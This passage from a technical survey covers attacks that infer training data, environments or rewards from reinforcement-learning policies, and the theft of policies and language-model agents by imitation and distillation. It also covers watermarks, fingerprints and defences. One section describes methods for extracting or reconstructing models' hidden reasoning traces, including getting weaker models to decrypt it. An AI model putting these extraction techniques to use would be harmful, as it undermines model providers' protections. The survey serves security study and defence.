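These results assume that the observer knows the discount factors, which are private training settings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this assumption. In a toy problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors tried was compatible with some reward, and about 40% of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks.

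*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a few experiments to infer the reward. A passive observer has to wait for the environment to change, and even this may not help, because the identifiability results require each agent to act optimally in its own environment. For the results to apply, the owner would have to retrain the policy after the change or release versions for different robots.

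### Recovering the training environment

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to infer a policy's training environment. In their motivating example, an agent learned to reach a goal on a grid with obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still took the same route. An observer could notice this without querying the agent.

Pan and colleagues' main attack needs much more access. The attacker can query the policy and knows the possible states and actions, where episodes start, and the reward function. The researchers generated 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 squares and trained a simulated robot on each. The robot received lidar distances in eight directions and could move in four directions or stay put. The attacker also knew the goal's location, the outer walls, and some construction rules, such as walls being one square thick.

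The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of guesses over many rounds. It starts with random floor plans that obey the rules, trains a policy on each, and counts the states where that policy takes the same action as the victim. The best plans go straight into the next round. The algorithm fills the remaining places by combining parts of two good plans and giving each square a 5% chance of switching between wall and free space. Pan and colleagues ran the search eight times and kept the highest-scoring plan.

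The table gives the share of squares that each method identified correctly as wall or free space:

| Search method | DQN victim | Policy-gradient victim |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 81.6% | 71.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.6% | 95.8% |

The genetic algorithm got about five of the 49 squares per plan wrong for the DQN victims and two for the policy-gradient victims. The policy-gradient victims revealed more because the attacker could read their full action probabilities. The attack counted two policies as matching in a state only if the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities was less than 0.02. An observer who sees one action at a time would need about 1,250 visits to the same state to estimate the probabilities that precisely if the victim chose evenly between two actions.

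This attack is useful only if the robot trained in one building and now works in another, because an observer who records it in the building where it trained can already tell from the lidar readings where the walls are. When the buildings differ, the recordings contain only its responses to readings from the second building, whereas Pan and colleagues' attacker could query the robot in any state.

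In a second attack, the attacker tries to identify the training environment from a list of candidates. The candidates differ in physical properties such as the friction of a road or the weight of a robot's torso. Pan and colleagues trained 32 policies in each candidate, then ran every policy in every candidate and recorded the mean and variance of its rewards. They trained a classifier on eight policies per candidate and tested it on the rest.

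| Task | Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| TORCS (driving) | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

This attacker must be able to run the victim in every candidate environment. An observer could run a copy of the victim instead, but the copy would have to respond to unfamiliar physics as the victim does, and recordings from one environment contain little evidence of how the victim would respond.

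*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses environment inference to check whether an agent has forgotten an environment whose owner has withdrawn permission to use it. The paper describes an adversary who closely observes the agent's actions in that environment, but its formal definition also gives the adversary access to the policy and the reward function. The paper's unlearning methods make the agent perform badly in the forgotten environment. An agent that never trained there might do better, so an observer could tell from unusually poor performance which environment the owner wanted removed.

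### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was part of the training data. The attacker must already have the record, such as a log of one driver's trip, and learns only whether the policy was trained on it. This can still be sensitive, for example if all the training records came from patients at one clinic. Attackers can infer much of what they want to know from knowledge of the task alone, but not whether a particular record was used in training.

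*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on policies for simulated robots. The policies learned from a fixed batch of trajectories collected by a separate exploration policy. The attacker sees the trained policy's trajectories but not its parameters. The attacker can also collect similar batches of data and train shadow models on them with the same algorithm.

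For each shadow model, the attacker pairs trajectories from the trained policy with trajectories that start in the same state and either were or weren't in that model's training data. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair using only the actions, then applies it to the victim. A collective version classifies 50 pairs at once.

The table gives the accuracy for single trajectories, followed by the accuracy for batches of 50. Guessing would be right about half the time.

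| Maximum steps | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67%, 72% | 55%, 65% | 62%, 88% |
| 50 | 76%, 89% | 70%, 84% | 69%, 94% |
| 100 | 82%, 96% | 79%, 86% | 71%, 97% |
| 200 | 83%, 95% | 81%, 96% | 79%, 98% |

Longer trajectories give the classifier more evidence, but they also produced better policies. Gomrokchi and colleagues suspect that a better policy has a more predictable relationship to its training data. The experiment changed trajectory length and policy quality together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Accuracy also fell significantly when the researchers trained the classifier on sequences of randomly sampled actions, which shows that the order of the actions matters.

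These accuracies would be less useful to an attacker searching for a few training trajectories among many others. For Hopper with 200 steps, the reported precision and recall imply that the classifier correctly flags 87% of the training trajectories but also flags about 18% of the others. If only one trajectory in 100 came from the training data, about 95% of those flagged would be false alarms.

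The victim's training algorithm favours actions similar to those in its data, so the victim tends to move like the exploration policy that collected the data. The classifier may therefore succeed by recognising that style of movement rather than by detecting whether particular trajectories were used in training. A harder test would compare trajectories used in training with unused ones from the same exploration policy.

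An observer could record the victim's actions passively, but would need a replica environment and the training algorithm to build the shadow models. The observer would also have to wait for the victim to start from the right states.

The later method ORL-Auditor infers which trajectories an agent trained on. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) count this as a form of membership inference in *PrivORL*. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) extends such tests to language models trained with automatically checkable rewards. Its method looks for changes in reward and behaviour relative to a reference model, but requires white-box access.

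### Private training and visible behaviour

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. A record can be a single transition or a whole trajectory, as Gong and colleagues explain. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is negligible, and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner used a certain trajectory. If the guarantee covers whole trajectories, no amount of watching the policy can justify raising that estimate above about 73%.

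The differential privacy guarantee doesn't hide facts that all the records share. If 1,000 trajectories contain rewards from the same function, changing the function can change all of them. For a group of $k$ records, the guarantee weakens from $\epsilon$ to $k\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the factor grows from $e^\epsilon \approx 2.7$ to $e^{1000}$, which is too large to give any useful protection.

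Private training is also meant to preserve useful behaviour. Gong and colleagues produced artificial training data with $\epsilon = 1$, and agents that learned maze tasks from it earned an average normalised return of 51.9, compared with 2 to 12 for data from other private methods. An observer could still see where the successful agents go in the maze.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether private training hides the reward in practice. They used eight private algorithms and nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to infinity (no privacy), on 24 maps of FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent's moves don't always go as intended. The attacker knew the environment and the complete policy, including its actions in states an observer might never see it reach, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a small reward function under which the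 policy clearly beats the alternatives.

The distance between the true and reconstructed rewards did not depend on the privacy budget. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the private algorithms fail to protect the reward. Some reconstructions showed obstacles or rewarding paths in the right places, although one also gave a high reward to a dead end.

However, the distances may be weak evidence of how much the policies reveal. Many rewards fit the same policy, so an attacker with a perfect record of a policy trained without privacy can still reconstruct a reward far from the true one. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method trained the DQN and PPO policies by adding noise with a standard deviation of 94,229 to a signal limited to a size of about 1. Those policies had probably learned almost nothing from the reward. If their reconstructions were as close to the true reward as those from policies trained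 without noise, the distance was probably a poor measure of leakage. A better measure would ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, and compare the attacker's estimate with one based on the task alone.

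## Copying as the goal: policy theft and language-model agents

A copy of a policy can be worth having even if the thief never attacks the original. By cloning a finished policy from recordings, the thief can avoid designing a reward, building a simulator and going through a long period of trial and error, as they would have to do to train one from scratch.

How much a thief saves by copying a policy depends on the method. With GAIL, the thief still has to train the copy in a replica environment, which, according to *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, takes about as many resources as training a new policy from scratch. GAIL therefore mainly saves the thief from having to design a reward, which is trivial for cart-pole.

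Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, assume that a thief working alone couldn't train an equally good policy, for example because the thief doesn't know the victim's algorithm or has less computing power. But in Pong, all the policies they trained independently reached the maximum score of 21, as the victim policies did. Theft makes more sense when the training data are hard to get, as with the private demonstrations that robot companies use to adapt policies for their customers.

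### A thief with queries but no environment

Some thieves can query a policy without knowing what it normally observes. Suppose a company sells access to a controller that turns four sensor readings into a motor command. The thief can send any four numbers and see the command, but has no simulator or recordings and doesn't know which readings occur in practice.

Most randomly guessed queries would be useless. If each of the four readings normally stays between −0.2 and 0.2, and the thief draws each one at random between −10 and 10, only about one query in 6 million has all four in the normal range. A copy trained on the answers would learn almost entirely from situations that never arise in normal operation.

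Stealthy Imitation, a 2024 attack, uses the victim's answers and a fitted reward model to approximate the distribution of the victim's normal inputs. It relies on the finding that a policy is harder to imitate when the queries resemble its normal inputs. This is probably because a controller makes fine adjustments within its normal range, whereas extreme readings may push the command to its limit. In tests on various control tasks with many inputs, the attack consistently outperformed earlier methods for stealing models without data.

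A passive observer, like the one in Behzadan and Hsu's experiments, already has what this thief must estimate, because every recorded observation comes from normal use. Queries give the thief wider coverage. The thief can, for example, change one reading at a time to see how the command responds. In the earlier example of a linear policy, a few such queries would have revealed the sign of the third weight, which no recording could.

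Queries alone aren't enough for DAgger, though, because the attacker also needs an environment to find out which states the copy reaches. An attacker with both recordings and queries would be better off than one with only recordings or only queries, since the recordings show which queries are worth making.

### A watermark in states that never occur

A watermark is a secret, distinctive feature that an owner builds into a policy to recognise stolen copies. Behzadan and Hsu's *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) proposes teaching the policy a particular sequence of actions in states outside its normal task. The same mechanism could let authorised people interrupt the policy. Behzadan and Hsu designed the watermark to detect direct theft of the policy, not imitation.

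Chen and colleagues tested whether such a watermark survives imitation. They created five states that never occur when the cart runs normally and numbered them 0 to 4. The policy had to push the cart one way in even-numbered states and the other way in odd-numbered states. A correct push earned a reward of 1 and led to the next state, with state 4 leading back to state 1. A wrong push earned a reward of −1 and ended the episode. They trained three watermarked policies with each of DQN, PPO and A2C until the reward reached 195, then copied them.

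The copies balanced the pole as well as the originals but did not reproduce the watermark. Recordings of normal operation contain none of the five states, so a copy cannot learn what the original does in them. A thief who copies a policy from recordings therefore removes this kind of watermark without knowing that it exists.

The test would also have been rather weak evidence in a dispute. A deterministic policy whose pushes in the five states were effectively coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the watermark. A stochastic policy can fail the test even if it carries the watermark. One that chooses the correct push 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. Chen and colleagues found that watermarked DQN policies did better in the special states than PPO or A2C policies, which sample their actions.

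A later watermark by the same group uses states from the ordinary environment, chosen so that the unusual responses do no damage. A recording could include such states, so a copy is more likely to inherit the mark. Tekgul and Asokan object that the method requires the owner to change both the training process and the reward function.

### Hidden marks and heritable marks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide a mark in the random numbers that a robot policy uses. The policies they study turn camera images and an instruction into a short series of motor commands, starting from a random vector $z$. The owner sometimes replaces $z$ with

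$$z' = \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,z + \kappa r$$

where $r$ is a second random vector, generated from a secret key, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the mark. Each number in $z$ and $r$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of each number in $z'$ is therefore $(1-\kappa^2) + \kappa^2 = 1$, so $z'$ looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key.

To check a suspect policy, the owner records the robot's commands, searches for the random vector that best explains them, and compares that vector with $r$. With 16 recorded runs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test identified the marked policy every time, for two models on two sets of robot tasks.

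The test can detect a thief who resells the original service, but not one who trains a copy. When Liu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train new policies on the marked policies' output, the test's AUC fell to 0.504 and 0.508. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a marked policy higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cloned policies learn an ordinary distribution of actions and sample from it with random numbers unrelated to the key.

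They also tried a cruder mark that a copy could learn. The robot's current state selects one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed biases for the random vector, so the same situation always produces the same slight tendency. This mark was still detectable after cloning, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87. But a careful observer could also find the repeated pattern. A copy trained only on recordings can't learn a mark that is indistinguishable from noise without the key, so owners have to give up secrecy if they want copies to carry the mark.

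In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025), the passive observer is the policy's owner. The watermark concentrates the random part of a robot's movements in a secret frequency band, which the owner can detect by watching the robot from a distance. Liu and colleagues point out that a thief can find the band by analysing the frequencies in the robot's movements, then filter it out with little loss of performance.

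### Fingerprints from existing weaknesses

A fingerprint is a peculiarity that the policy already has, so the owner doesn't need to change its training. FLARE looks for "masks", fixed patterns of small pixel changes that mislead the victim policy in almost any frame but don't mislead independently trained policies in the same way. A verifier shows masked frames to the suspected copy for 40 steps and compares its actions with the victim's on the same frames. A mask counts as a vote for theft if the two policies take the same action on at least half of the steps. The verifier tests up to ten masks, and the majority decides.

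Tekgul and Asokan tested six victim policies, each of which played Pong or Ms. Pac-Man. The masks identified every unmodified copy and never falsely implicated an independent policy. The next table shows what happened when the thief trained a stolen copy for another 200 episodes to disguise it. A loss of 100% would mean the copy did as badly as if it always chose the worst action.

| Stolen policy | Agreement with the victim | Performance lost |
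|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 94% | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | 90% | 0% |
| Pong, PPO | 88% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 62% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 16% | 87% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 25% | 51% |

The fingerprint disappeared only when the extra training also ruined the policy. Adversarial training hid the theft better, cutting agreement to 4% for a stolen DQN policy in Pong with no loss of performance. But agreement stayed between 84% and 89% if the owner had already adversarially trained the victim policy.

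All these thieves started with the victim's actual network. Tekgul and Asokan also tried to copy policies with the method of Chen and colleagues but couldn't obtain good copies, perhaps because Chen and colleagues had tested it on simpler tasks. They therefore left open whether a fingerprint survives imitation. It may not, because they select masks that don't work on other policies with the same architecture and algorithm, which removes the shared weaknesses that help perturbations transfer. To inherit the fingerprint, a copy would have to reproduce the victim's particular responses to perturbed frames, which ordinary recordings don't contain.

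### Transcripts as trajectories

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. An agent's trajectory consists of a prompt followed by the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

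Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, write such a record as

$$\tau = \{x, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T)\}$$

where $x$ is the task, $a_n$ is what the agent writes at step $n$ and $o_n$ is the result it gets back. A developer can train another model, the student, to predict each $a_n$ from everything before it. Training ignores errors in predicting the results, since the environment produces those. This is behaviour cloning with the same logarithmic loss as before, applied to text.

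These records are expensive and slow to make. According to Meng and colleagues, manual annotation for coding tasks costs about $100 per task, and one set of 120 web tasks took more than 1,000 hours. Yet a small number of records can be valuable. They cite SWE-Gym, in which training on only 491 software trajectories raised a model's success rate by 14 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They also cite AgentTrek, in which training on artificial web trajectories doubled a model's score on a test of finding the right place on a screen.

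The student already had most of the knowledge it needed from its earlier training, and the 491 trajectories taught it to use that knowledge over many steps. An untrained network could not learn to repair software from so few examples. The gains also don't show how much the choice of teacher matters. As with the safe robots in the donor experiment, recordings of another competent agent might have worked nearly as well.

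A thief who copies a coding agent also has an advantage over one who copies a robot, because the environment may be just public code and its tests, which the thief can run at little expense. The student model can therefore learn from transcripts first and then practise in that environment.

### Marks that pass to a student

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) used a controlled test to measure how much ability passed from a teacher model to a student, and whether a fingerprint passed with it. The student, a Llama-2 model, was trained only on the ordinary outputs of the teacher, a Mistral model. The student's accuracy rose from 53% to 69%, closing about 60% of the gap to the teacher's 79%. Its agreement with the teacher rose from 49% to 68%, though some of that increase would follow from the higher accuracy alone.

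The fingerprint is specially optimised text that the owner adds to questions. The student's fingerprint score rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 after, compared with 1.00 for the teacher. Whether a student inherits a fingerprint depends heavily on the kind of fingerprint. Three other fingerprinting methods also scored 1.00 on the teacher, but none scored higher on the trained student than on the untrained one.

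*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint called PROSE that affects how a model normally responds in one subject area. Because the fingerprint is present in ordinary answers, a student model trained on them can inherit it even if the thief never records any secret test questions. When the subject was school mathematics, the owner could identify a student even if only 5% of its training examples came from that subject.

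Meng and colleagues developed a watermark for agent transcripts, called ActHook. The owner adds a harmless extra action to some trajectories, such as listing a folder's contents after creating a file, and puts a secret phrase in the prompts of those trajectories. A student trained on them learns to perform the extra action more often when the phrase is present. The owner then queries a suspect model with and without the phrase. If $q_k$ and $q_c$ are the true rates of the extra action in the two cases, the number of queries needed is

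$$n \ge \left(\frac{u\,\sigma_c + v\,\sigma_k}{q_k - q_c}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of a single query's result (1 if the extra action appears, 0 if it doesn't), so that $\sigma^2 = q(1-q)$ in each case. The factors $u$ and $v$ depend on how many errors the owner accepts. They are about 2.33 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 1.64 for a missed-case rate of 5%. With these values, the owner needs 26 queries if the phrase raises the rate from 5% to 30%, but about 400 if it raises the rate only to 10%.

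Across mathematics, web search and software tasks, ActHook averaged an AUC of 0.943 on a 7-billion-parameter model. The AUC stayed above 0.85 when the thief filtered, paraphrased or summarised the transcripts. The extra actions are visible but hard to distinguish from an agent's normal precautions.

An observer may also try to copy the watermark itself. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) considers marks that let an owner prove which agent produced a log, for example in a dispute over a shopping agent's purchase. An observer who collects enough marked logs may learn which actions the watermark favours in each situation. The observer could then forge logs that appear to come from the owner's agent, which can do more harm than removing a mark.

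### Watching and querying a language model

Training on someone else's transcripts is a passive attack, even if another person queried the model to produce them. The newsletter weijinresearch points out that users share logs of coding agents on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where a thief can collect them without contacting the model's provider. Thieves can also buy records of other people's conversations, in which case the provider sees only its customers' normal use. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

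Most of the publicly alleged cases involve querying. The companies call this "distillation", the general name for training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

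| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The alleged campaigns illustrate two advantages of querying a model over reading its transcripts. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Through such queries, a thief can get feedback on the student model's own mistakes, as DAgger does with an expert's labels, whereas an observer sees only the teacher's work. A thief who sends queries can also switch targets quickly. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours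 of its release.

In a letter of 12 February 2026, OpenAI similarly told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies used intermediaries to get around access restrictions.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The US agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

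Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that American developers are also accused of training on other people's data without permission. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

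Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much ability the student models gained. The most direct test would be to compare the accused companies' models with versions trained without Claude's output, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include this comparison.

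### What hidden reasoning removes from the record

Many providers now show only a model's answer and a short summary of its reasoning. The hidden reasoning can include failed attempts, checks and intermediate steps, all of which could help to train a student. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary. One summary covered only the formatting of the answer and left out all the mathematics.

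Hiding the reasoning withholds less information when the target is an agent. A coding agent's commands often run on the user's own computer, so the user can still record the commands and their results. A student model can learn from these records what the agent did, but not why.

Thieves can also try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trains a separate model to write a detailed chain of reasoning from a question, an answer and, where available, a summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better on mathematics, science and coding tests than students trained on answers and summaries. They also did better than students trained on reasoning from a substitute model, which suggests that the victim's visible output helped. *RECAST* (2026) applies the same idea when only the final answer is visible.

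A reconstruction can be useful even if it differs from the original reasoning, because any valid route to the answer can teach a student. The model that writes the reconstruction must supply some of its content, so the student isn't learning only from the victim. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used a version of this approach with Claude itself, asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) gives initial evidence that reasoning obtained through similar prompting can improve smaller students, though the visible text may not be faithful to the hidden reasoning.

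Hidden reasoning can also leak. Some providers send it to the user in encrypted form, and the user's software returns it with the next request. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that an attacker could get weaker models from the same provider to write out this reasoning in plain text. The attack worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but stopped working after the researchers reported it. Public agent logs had been a particular risk, because they can contain encrypted reasoning that the people sharing them can neither read nor remove.

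In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), OpenAI reported an attempt in July to extract hidden reasoning and linked it to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reported 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each, so no single account would have stood out by its volume. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

Some publicly released models also show signs of having learned from other companies' hidden reasoning, but these signs do not prove it. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers behind the August attack, told The Stack that the observations needed "a lot of caveats". The value of the hidden text also varies. In 9 of the 18 traces the researchers recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it.

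## Defences against an observer

Companies that run language models can detect some model theft because the thief has to send them large numbers of requests. An observer sends none, so query monitoring and rate limits don't help. The owner of a delivery robot also cannot hide its movements from people on the same pavement, but can still make their recordings less complete or harder to learn from, or make a model trained on them less useful.

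### Encrypting the channels

Encryption protects against an eavesdropper who taps the signals between sensors, policy and motors, because it hides the observation-action pairs that behaviour cloning needs. Rewards are even easier to protect, because a policy that has finished training doesn't need them and the operator can stop sending them. This rules out DQfD unless the observer can work out the rewards from the task.

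Encryption doesn't hide the size, timing or direction of data packets. In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) tested whether these reveal what a robot arm is doing when it receives commands over an encrypted link. They recorded 50 examples each of picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. They assumed that the attacker owns an identical arm and can study its traffic. Four classifiers designed to recognise websites identified the action in 26.5% to 71.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers' own classifier, which looks for the traffic patterns of individual commands, was right 97% of the time.

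The arm followed scripts rather than a trained policy, and the attacker only had to choose among four known actions. Knowing that an arm is pouring water could violate a patient's privacy, but it provides very little data for training a copy of a policy. Longer sequences of actions may also be harder to recognise. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) reports that encrypted traffic revealed a remotely operated robot's individual movements more easily than combinations of them.

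Hiding the traffic patterns takes a lot of bandwidth. When Tang and colleagues padded every packet to a multiple of 800 bytes, bandwidth use rose by about 700% and the classifier was still about 70% accurate. Sending packets at a constant rate, with dummy packets to fill the gaps, reduced accuracy to 31% but had a bandwidth overhead of 478 times. The classifier probably still beat guessing because the defence doesn't hide how long each action takes. Delay is also a problem because the arm's control loop runs 1,000 times per second.

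Much lighter padding can work against an unprepared attacker. In tests of an attack on the Wi-Fi traffic of household devices, *WiFinger* (2025) found that adding one to five random bytes to each packet was the most effective defence, as long as the attacker didn't adapt to it.

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that efficient encrypted systems must leak something. Under their conditions, an eavesdropper's measurements reveal at least

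$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{2}\right)^2$$

bits of information about which activity is taking place. $\Delta$ is the difference between two activities in some traffic statistic, $C$ limits how much transmission distorts the traffic, $L$ is the statistic's sensitivity to distortion, and $\rho$ is the share of the difference that reaches the eavesdropper. With $\Delta = L = 1$, $C = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the minimum is about 0.03 bits, whereas a full bit would settle which of two equally likely activities is taking place. The theorem no longer applies once $C$ reaches $\Delta/2L$, which is 0.5 here. An operator can therefore escape it by distorting the traffic enough, but only by giving up efficiency.

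Language-model providers already send words in batches and pad their messages, according to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025). Neither these measures nor hiding a model's reasoning stops an observer from using the visible answers.

### Random choices among good actions

Behzadan and Hsu suggest making a policy harder to copy by having it choose randomly among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose the action values in some state are 10, 9.8 and 4, and the owner tolerates a loss of up to 0.5. The policy can then choose either of the first two actions, but not the third, which is 6 worse than the best. If it chooses between the first two with equal probability, it loses 0.1 on average at that step.

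The published algorithm reverses the inequality. It allows actions that are worse than the best by *at least* the tolerance, so a policy that followed it as printed would choose between the actions worth 10 and 4.

Even with the inequality corrected, the scheme doesn't achieve its stated aim of keeping the total loss below the tolerance, because it checks each state separately. A policy that gives up 0.5 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, can lose

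$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

in total, which is half the maximum return in cart-pole. To guarantee a total loss of at most 0.5, the owner would have to set the tolerance in each state to 0.005, and the action worth 9.8 would no longer qualify.

An observer can also average out independent noise. Suppose a policy takes its preferred action 80% of the time and another action otherwise. An observer who sees 25 choices in the same state and picks the most frequent one has an over 99.9% chance of finding the preferred action. A copy built this way may do better than the original because it leaves out the noise. Observers rarely see exactly the same state 25 times, but a neural network can average over similar states.

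If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the observer can't tell which is better but hardly needs to, because the owner has already made sure both are good. Randomisation therefore mainly delays an observer who wants to copy the policy, because learning a stochastic policy takes more recordings. Behzadan and Hsu present their scheme as an idea for future work and did not test how long the delay would be.

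Randomness is more useful against an opponent who has to predict the next move, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Least-inferable policies

More randomness can make a policy easier to infer if it also makes the agent wander about in view of the observer. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, address this trade-off. Their observer tries to estimate $P_{s,q}$, the probability that the agent moves from state $s$ to state $q$. They measure what one move reveals by

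$$\iota_s = \frac{1}{\sum_q P_{s,q}(1-P_{s,q})}$$

This measure comes from Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from data. At a junction with two exits, $\iota_s$ is 2 if the agent chooses them equally often and about 5.6 if it chooses one 90% of the time. It is infinite if the agent always takes the same exit, because one observation is then treated as enough to learn the choice.

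The owner looks for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_s x_s\,\iota_s$$

while still reaching the target with a required probability. Here $x_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, counting only states the observer can see. A direct route through 10 junctions with 90:10 choices has a total of about 56. A wandering route through 40 junctions with 50:50 choices has a total of 80, so it leaks more even though each move is less predictable.

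On an 11 by 11 grid, Karabag and colleagues compared their policy with policies that maximise the randomness of the whole path. The two kinds of policy behaved similarly when only short paths were allowed. With longer paths, the random policies wandered more, and the observer used the extra observations to learn their transition probabilities more accurately.

A policy that hides individual moves can still reveal the overall route. On a larger map of four regions joined by bridges, the least-inferable policy always left a region by the same bridge. Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for this, which made the agent vary the bridges it used but increased the expected number of observed moves from 82 to 98.

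The method puts a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate. But this limit falls as the observer collects more recordings, because each one adds information. If an agent passes each of 10 junctions once per trip and is equally likely to take either of two exits at each, the limit on the total squared error is 5 after one trip and 0.05 after 100 trips.

Karabag and colleagues also assume that the observer has no other information. An observer who knows the map, the target and the method could solve the same optimisation problem and obtain the policy without watching the agent.

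### Ensembles that spoil imitation

In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) train several policies together and choose one at random for each episode. An observer who doesn't know which policy is acting pools the recordings and learns

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $p(i \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $i$ is the one acting when the agent is in state $s$. Training maximises the ensemble's return minus $\beta$ times the return of this pooled copy.

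Zhan and colleagues tested ensembles of two policies on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent loses 1 point for each step before the goal. They trained the copies on a million recorded steps. An optimal policy has an average return of −9.

| Ensemble | Its return | Return of its copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to spoil imitation | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, with a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Poorly trained | −44.59 | −44.52 |

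The owner's agent needed about 80% more steps than an optimal one, while the thief's copy needed almost five times as many. There is reason to doubt that this gap would appear in other tasks. Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has one door to the goal and one to the other room. Policy 1 always enters the goal from B, going there first if it starts in A, and policy 2 always enters from A. Each policy takes 1.5 steps on average.

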